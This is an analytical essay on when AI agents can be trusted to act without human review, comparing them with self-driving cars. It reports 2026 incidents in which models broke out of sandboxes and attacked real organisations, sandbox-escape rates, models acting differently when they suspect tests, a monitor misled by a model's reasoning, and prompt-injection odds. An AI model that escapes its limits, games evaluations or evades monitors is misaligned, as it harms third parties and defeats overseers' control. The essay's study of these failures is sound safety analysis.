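Karpathy agreed that casual programming can tolerate errors but disagreed that important software can. He said a mistake there might expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and called the possible harm "almost unbounded". Patel added that an agent would produce seven years of a human programmer's output in much less time.

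The formula for reviewing actions lets both of them be right about different tasks. With *c* at 5 cents and *s* at 13.6%, the failure rate at which a person's review stops paying depends on the loss:

| Loss from one harmful action | Review stops paying below |
|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 136 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 13,600 |
| $5 million | 1 in 13.6 million |

Every tenfold increase in the potential loss requires one more nine of reliability. If reliability improved by one nine a year, people would stop reviewing $50 actions five years before $5 million ones. Users can also shorten the wait by making mistakes less expensive. A backup that reduces a $5,000 loss to $50 lowers the reliability required by two nines, and a trading firm's position limit similarly reduces potential losses.

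Patel also relayed the objection that cars had to learn to see and to acquire some common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down another road, whereas general AI models already have much of this. Using them in a new field might therefore be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy conceded that a general model may make specialised work easier, but said that language models still had many gaps and that he didn't know how much they could do without extra work.

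Evidence since then partly supports each of them. Agents did quickly become useful across many kinds of programming, but Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work show that a model can have plenty of general knowledge and still not produce work an employer would accept unchecked.

Karpathy also doubted that driverless cars were finished, because remote workers might be doing more than people realised, though he said he was guessing. Waymo's later staffing figures suggest that remote workers do a small but not negligible part of the work.

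### How Karpathy and Patel changed their minds

In that October interview, Karpathy said that agents could not yet do an employee's work because "they just don't work", and expected fixing them to take about a decade. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that by December he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand to leaving about 80% to agents. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

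This changed his view of how useful agents are more than his view of how far to trust them. In January he still advised anyone with code that mattered to "watch them like a hawk", since the models made subtle conceptual errors and built on wrong assumptions without checking. He also noticed that his ability to write code was fading, as Bainbridge would have predicted. But watching is hard to keep up. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes remarks from 2026 in which Karpathy said that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the model and had "trusted the system more and more".

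Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), so he now has an interest in how people see coding agents. He changed his mind several months before joining.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he thought this was most of a decade away, and AI's success in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, which is evidence about autonomy as well as ability.

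Eleven days later, however, Patel said that current AI systems were still worse than people at almost everything (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). They do best where software can check the answer. His forecast depends on AI research being checkable enough for AI to speed it up, and on the resulting models being better at everything else. Others expect a longer wait, including the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

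Even a correct forecast of agents' ability would not be enough to predict how quickly people will let them act alone. Faster progress would lower *p* sooner, but it could also lead people to give agents work with a much larger *L*.

### Slow institutions, fast software

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are harder to test because it is difficult to anticipate every condition under which they will be used.

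One example is a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" sepsis that physicians had already started to treat.

Narayanan and Kapoor think self-driving cars show why practice doesn't fix such problems quickly. AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess by playing against itself, improved in hours because losing a game harms nobody. Cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving and the driving produced better data. But each round of driving could be only somewhat larger than the last without putting people at risk, and the process took over two decades. Agents that book travel or answer customers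 face a milder version of this constraint. Much of what they need to know isn't written down, so companies may have to repeat the process in each industry, or even each organisation.

In their conversation, Patel pointed out that running another copy of a model costs much less than building another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He still expected society, the law and insurers to slow things down, and wondered what the equivalent would be of the prank in which people stop a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it.

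Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the point about copying by arguing that releasing software to everyone doesn't mean people use it, because they need time to change how they work. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now old, but in November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still held that human and organisational change would determine the pace, though they also called advanced AI transformative.

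Their argument is stronger for starting to use agents than for giving more autonomy to agents already in use. A hospital that adopts an AI prescriber has to change its procedures, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. But when a coding agent stops asking for approval, the programmer can accept the change by doing nothing and has to make an effort to keep the old level of supervision, so habit favours more autonomy.

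### Eleven years and eighteen months

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public 11 years after Google's project began. Claude Code adopted automated checks as its new default about 18 months after release. These periods start at different stages of development, since Google's 11 years include much of the work of inventing the technology, while Claude Code came out after years of research on language models. Before he left for Tesla in 2017, Karpathy was working at OpenAI on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He now thinks the attempt was far too early.

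| Measured from | Waymo | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Early work on the technology | 11 years (2009 to 2020) | At least 9 years (2017 or earlier to 2026) |
| First supervised use by the public | 3 years (2017 to 2020) | 18 months (February 2025 to August 2026) |

Coding agents and self-driving cars differ little on the first measure, but coding agents were about twice as fast on the second. Both comparisons are rough, because Karpathy's early agent wasn't a coding agent and Waymo's first public service covered only part of one metropolitan area.

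The end points also differ. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't take over the driving, but a programmer using auto mode can still interrupt the agent and read the code before releasing it. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, lets agents in auto mode work unsupervised on research overnight and has people review the resulting code in the morning.

The 18 months also don't measure how long users took to stop supervising, because many had turned off all the prompts before the default changed. Waymo's passengers had no such choice, because the company decided when to remove the safety driver.

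## Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Waymo justified its driverless cars with supervised driving, simulation and, later, a long crash record. A developer could collect similar evidence about an AI agent by testing it, logging its work under supervision and releasing it in stages. That evidence would predict the agent's unsupervised behavior less reliably than it does for cars, because agents do more varied work, change faster and may behave differently when they infer that they are being monitored.

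### Open-ended tasks

Waymo can list the conditions in which its cars may drive, but the user of a general-purpose agent can ask it to do anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this breadth generality and treat it as separate from autonomy. A year of filing receipts correctly is weak evidence that an agent can negotiate a contract, even if the same model does both jobs.

The best reply is that an agent's tools, accounts and sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what software can reach) can serve as its domain. Zheng and colleagues note that an organisation may give a less capable system more freedom if it tightly limits the system's scope. An agent that can only read one folder and save drafts in another will still meet surprises, but the worst it can do is write a bad draft. Adding a browser and an email account makes the domain open-ended again, because much office work passes through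 them.

A sandbox also protects people only while its boundary holds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches the edge of its domain, but most of these models carried on, in runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports a similar case in a test that was accidentally impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, though it did no damage.

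### Counting without miles

A mile of driving is a rough unit, but a fairly consistent one. An agent's actions vary far more, since a single action could be listing the files in a folder or deleting a company's customer database.

The 2026 incidents show how much the incident rate depends on the unit chosen. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It eventually searched about 481 million, most of which probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The rate was much higher in AISI's tests that July, in which AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

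| Runs counted | Runs with serious unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in Anthropic's widest search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's first search, where internet access seemed possible | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5, with internet access on | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

The three rows cover different models and tasks, so they don't estimate the same thing. But a developer who wanted a reassuring failure rate could get one by including runs in which nothing could have gone wrong.

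Averages also mislead when a few errors cause most of the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes three kinds of mistake.

| Loss from one mistake | How often it happens | Average loss per action |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 100 actions | 1 cent |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 cents |
| $100 million | 1 in 10 million | $10 |

If an AI agent makes a $100 million mistake about once in every 10 million actions, a record of a million actions has about a 90% chance of containing none. Anyone relying on a record without one would estimate the average loss at 11 cents per action, when the true figure is about $10. Cars have rare disasters too, but the damage a single car can do in one crash is limited.

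A developer could do as aviation regulators do and set a separate maximum failure rate for each level of severity. Agents have an advantage in the milder categories because they build up experience quickly. A widely used agent could complete three million actions in a day, enough to rule out a failure rate above one in a million if none of them failed. For the most severe mistakes, the developer would need more than a clean record, such as a restriction that makes those mistakes impossible.

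### Models that last a few months

By November 2026, Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5, the model AISI tested in July, with version 5.1 and then 5.2. A safety record can therefore describe a model that nobody uses any more.

A newer model isn't always safer than an older one. After the break-ins, Anthropic built coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, and measured how often each model tried to do so.

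| Model family | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (version in brackets) |
|---|---|
| Opus | 56% (4.6), 48% (4.7), 35% (4.8), 15% (5) |
| Sonnet | 70% (4.6), 26% (5) |
| Mythos | 59% (5), 0% (5.1) |

The rate fell within each family, but a prediction for Mythos 5 based on the fall to 35% for Opus would have been badly wrong. AISI's July tests also suggest that Mythos 5 was unusual. They found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs across seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If nine of those ten runs were among Mythos 5's 43, the other six models together had one in 79 runs.

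Anthropic traces part of the difference to a choice it made in training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting round it. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it much more usable and the two scored about the same on alignment tests. It now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake. A car company could make a similar mistake with a software update, but in this case Anthropic's own tests barely showed the change.

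Self-driving cars change too. Waymo reruns old scenarios on each new version, and developers of AI agents can do the same. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Such regression tests carry some evidence over from one model to the next, but they mostly check for known faults.

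A short trial can recover much of the rest. Suppose an old model causes harm once in a million actions, and there is a 5% chance that its replacement is 100 times worse. Before anybody tries the replacement, its expected rate of harm is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 6 per million actions

Now suppose the replacement completes 30,000 supervised actions without causing harm. A model 100 times worse than the original, which would cause harm about once in 10,000 actions, would have only a 5% chance of doing that, since (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05. The chance that the replacement is that much worse falls to about 0.3%, and its expected rate of harm to about 1.3 per million actions. The trial needs only 1% of the three million actions it would take to establish the original record from scratch.

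This works only if a bad replacement shows its faults in ordinary use. Faults that appear only in rare situations take time and money to find. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate new models.

### Adversaries

Few people gain anything by misleading a self-driving car, although pranksters sometimes put a traffic cone on a Waymo. An agent with access to someone's email or bank account is a much more attractive target. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who hijacks an agent, for instance by prompt injection, could use the confidential information it reveals to harm the user and find more victims.

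An attacker chooses what the agent reads, so a failure rate from ordinary use doesn't measure the risk of an attack. Suppose a hidden instruction misleads an agent once in 1,000 random attempts. An attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and with 3,000 the chance is 95%. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording on every copy of the agent until the developer blocks it.

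Trading is a closer precedent than driving for deliberate manipulation, because other traders make money by exploiting a program's predictable behavior. Prosecutors said that one trader had contributed to the Flash Crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. Trading firms can't rule out that someone will manipulate their software, so they cap how much it can lose.

The best reply on behalf of agents is that software can work among adversaries for decades if its owner limits what an attacker can gain. An agent that reads web pages from strangers could, for example, be denied access to passwords and private files. But while a position limit caps financial losses, the harm from a leaked document is hard to cap because the attacker can copy it as often as they like.

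### Copies of the same mistake

When many people use one model, they all depend on the same judgement. In one of the 2026 incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. The runs had not communicated, but they started from the same instructions, and each mistook the company for the fictional target with the same name.

Correlation also makes a long record less informative. If actions come in groups of *m* that tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always match), then *n* actions carry roughly as much information as

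*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Take three million clean actions in groups of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.1. They are worth only about 30,000 independent actions, so they rule out failure rates above about one in 10,000, instead of one in a million. Groups like this could arise whenever many users ask an agent to do much the same thing.

An automated check can share the agent's mistake too. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which reviews records after the event, would have caught Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The Trident's three autopilot channels were so reliable because they could fail independently, whereas this monitor relied on the same reasoning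 that had misled the agent.

Developers can make failures less correlated by using a different model to check the agent, hiding the agent's reasoning from one of two monitors, or releasing a new model to a few users first. An advantage of sharing one model is that a single correction reaches every copy. Waymo's record suggests that a fleet with shared faults can be safer than a varied population of human drivers. Shared faults are most dangerous when the copies act at once, before anyone has noticed the first mistake.

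### What went wrong in the 2026 break-ins

A self-driving car that enters a closed lane has misread the road, but it is less clear what kind of failure the AI models' break-ins were. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September, the company had decided that this interpretation put too much trust in what the models wrote.

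Anthropic changed its position partly because of an experiment that nobody could run on a human employee. The company restarted each model from points partway through the incident, edited what the model could see, and checked whether its actions changed.

- **Mythos 5** acknowledged possible harm more often when the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, but it carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
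- **Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this.
- **An internal research model** had stopped by itself on realising that its surroundings were real. In most reruns it continued, so the original stop may have been lucky.

Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to hide their actions, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* gives a similar interpretation of a separate incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI described a model that was "hyperfocused" on solving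 its challenge.

Anthropic was assessing its own products, though it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. AISI's researchers studied the July incident separately. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulated versions of the incident, even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, although the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

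These findings are worrying, but they don't show that the models were plotting anything. The models were asked to hack, and the tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Claude Code's auto mode would probably have prevented the harm in two of the three incidents Anthropic tested it on. In the third, it would have blocked only 7% of the model's actions.

The lack of concealment is also somewhat reassuring, because investigators had full logs of what the models did, which makes actions hard to hide. But models that hid their intentions well would be harder to find than models that hid nothing.

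### When the agent knows it is being tested

A Tesla's supervised record is weak evidence of how it would drive alone because the driver prevents some crashes, but the car steers the same way whether or not the driver is awake. An AI agent might behave differently when it thinks someone is watching. If it does harm at a rate *w* when it thinks it is being watched and *u* when it thinks it isn't, a supervised record measures *w*, but the person removing the supervision needs to know *u*.

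Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

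The 96% figure counts how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which doesn't show that it believed this or acted on it. The figure's significance also depends on how often the model has the same suspicion in real work. If that rate is also 96%, the suspicion can't help the model tell tests from real work, and it may behave well in both just in case. If the rate is only 5%, the model could behave well in nearly every test and differently in real work.

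Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. For its audits of Mythos 5.2, it used readings of the model's internal activity and had a judge score each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the model apparently treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or might take risks because it thinks the situation isn't real. cheema argues that a model which recognises tests is acceptable as long as it behaves the same way in them as it does elsewhere.

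*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured the effect directly. The experiment gave Claude models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the first sentence of the instructions said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no announcement | Took the shortcut, test announced |
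|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A tester who always announced the test would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold. Fable 5.1 would have looked much worse, but its test result would have been a better guide to its ordinary behaviour. peralice calls the work, which used one artificial task, very tentative. The extra sentence may also have worked as an instruction, by telling the model that somebody cared how it got the answer. If so, a model that cheated less after reading it wasn't necessarily being deceptive.

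Because models can recognise tests, it is also hard to tell whether newer ones are safer. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in reconstructed incidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about the reason, and gives the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic is cautious about its 30% figure. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better in the real world if they could reliably recognise it, but Mythos 5 could not be relied on to do so.

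### Errors and intentions

An agent can do harm by failing at what it is trying to do or by achieving something nobody wanted. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes a similar distinction between mistakes and unauthorised actions or unsanctioned strategies. The break-ins fall somewhere between a simple error and a hidden aim, because the models were pursuing goals that people had given them, but with too little regard for anybody in the way.

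Greater reliability mainly reduces errors. It may do nothing about misaligned intent, and a more capable agent would be better at carrying out a harmful plan. The next table uses invented numbers, in which misaligned actions stay at one per million while errors fall tenfold at each step.

| Harmful errors per million actions | Misaligned actions per million | Total | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
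| 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 91% |

By the third row, the agent does harm about 50 times less often than it did at first, so its user has good reason to stop checking every action and to connect it to more important accounts. But misaligned actions are exactly as common as before, and the added access lets each one do more damage. The agent was given that access because it made fewer errors, before anyone had ruled out misalignment.

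Misaligned actions that occur at a constant rate are also easier to detect, because some would eventually appear in the record. An agent that deliberately waited for valuable access before misbehaving would have a perfect record until then. The rule of three assumes that past actions are representative of later ones, which is not true if the agent behaved well because it expected to be caught otherwise. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* raises this concern because organisations already give agents broad access to their networks for cyber defence. A model that had cooperated in testing might collect passwords or resist being shut down once it had that access.

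Nothing in Anthropic's account of the break-ins shows an agent waiting in this way. The closest evidence may be that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models attacked, but a variant it had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. Flawed training can therefore produce an agent that behaves much worse than related models. Developers want to find such a model before release, but AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes testing whether a model will misbehave as "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what it can do. Anthropic's own pre-release audits did not reveal problems as severe as those in the break-ins.

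People also hide their intentions, and employers still trust them with access. But an employer can usually assume that its staff are not all copies of one person and that the threat of prison deters them from crime.

### Unannounced checks

Better test design could narrow the gap between supervised and unsupervised behaviour. A developer can review a random sample of the agent's completed work, or mix unannounced tests in with real tasks. If the agent can't tell a check from an ordinary task, the rule of three applies again, and 3,000 clean checks would show with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in at most one in 1,000 comparable situations.

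Suppose instead that the agent recognises a fraction *k* of the checks and always behaves well in those. Only the rest are informative, so the upper bound on its misconduct when it does not suspect a check becomes

3 / (*n* × (1 − *k*))

| Share of checks recognised | Highest misconduct rate compatible with 3,000 clean checks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 96% | 2.5% |

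The last row assumes that every suspicion like those AISI found means the agent has correctly recognised a check and then behaves well, which is probably far too pessimistic. Even under that assumption, the checks would keep some value. A developer could compensate by running more checks, or by building them from records of real work so that they are harder to recognise.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because in 2026 models described the real internet as simulated and went ahead with the bad behaviour.

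Investigators can also study agents in ways they can't study people. They can read a complete log, restart the agent from any step and change one fact at a time. After Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, the model's professed belief that it was in a simulation looked much less convincing. But the developer usually controls the logs, so outsiders need access to them. Apollo Research has proposed that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) mentions a first pilot with OpenAI.

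Data from real use reveals harm only after somebody has suffered it, whereas unannounced tests avoid that problem. Waymo accepted this kind of risk when it put cars on the road before it had a driverless record. Accepting it seems reasonable for agents whose mistakes are minor and reversible, but it is much harder to defend for an agent whose first serious misconduct could be irreversible.

### The case against full autonomy

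Mitchell and colleagues, researchers at Hugging Face, think developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints people set in advance. They examined how giving an agent more control affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. More control could help or harm efficiency and some other values. The risks to privacy, safety and security grew as users gave up more control. They found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit.

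Mitchell and colleagues argue, in part, that an agent's errors can combine. Each step may look safe while the sequence does damage, and an agent that writes its own code could get around a safeguard that its developers thought was solid. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

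One answer is that added risk alone isn't a decisive objection. Every extra mile of driving adds risk, and people still drive because the benefits are worth it. A fair comparison also has to include the errors people make when they're in control. Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, and auto mode caught dangerous commands far more often than human testers did. Keeping a person in charge of each step could make some agents more dangerous if it replaced a better automated check.

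Some advocates of full autonomy hope that highly general AI would counteract human irrationality or help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over an AI like that. Their reply is reasonable unless the benefits depend on giving up all human control, and it is hard to see why helping with climate change would require that.

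"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" defines full autonomy in two ways that would ban different systems. Its summary table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level. Coding agents now do this every day, usually inside limits, and banning them would stop a great deal of useful work that programmers can test and reverse. The paper's stricter wording covers only agents that write and run code beyond predefined constraints. That excludes most coding agents, so a ban based on it would apply to few products that companies openly sell.

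Zheng and colleagues offer an alternative that relies less on a single cutoff. At their fourth level of permission, people set the goals and constraints beforehand but no longer approve individual actions. At the fifth, an organisation sets policies and delegates the decisions. Both levels need much stronger justification than the lower ones, and reviewers can reduce an agent's permission later. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework is also a reason to look at more than autonomy, since an agent that acts entirely alone but can affect very little may be safer than a closely supervised one with access to a power station.

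The missile example supports human control where one error could be catastrophic, which is also why airliners have kept two pilots. But the people in 1980 succeeded by comparing separate warning systems. Someone who could see only the faulty display would have been much less useful. An approval prompt that shows a person only the agent's own account puts them in roughly that position.

When Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper, companies were holding back from releasing agents that made purchases on their own. Dots can now make purchases, though American subscribers still approve them. Partial autonomy of the kind Mitchell and colleagues recommend has therefore proved commercially possible, at least for shopping.

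Their argument is strongest against letting an agent change or escape its own limits. Most replies to the differences between agents and cars depend on a limit, such as a sandbox, a spending cap or a check that the agent can't switch off. Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of Anthropic's coding tests. Mythos 5.1 never tried, but it may have known it was being tested.
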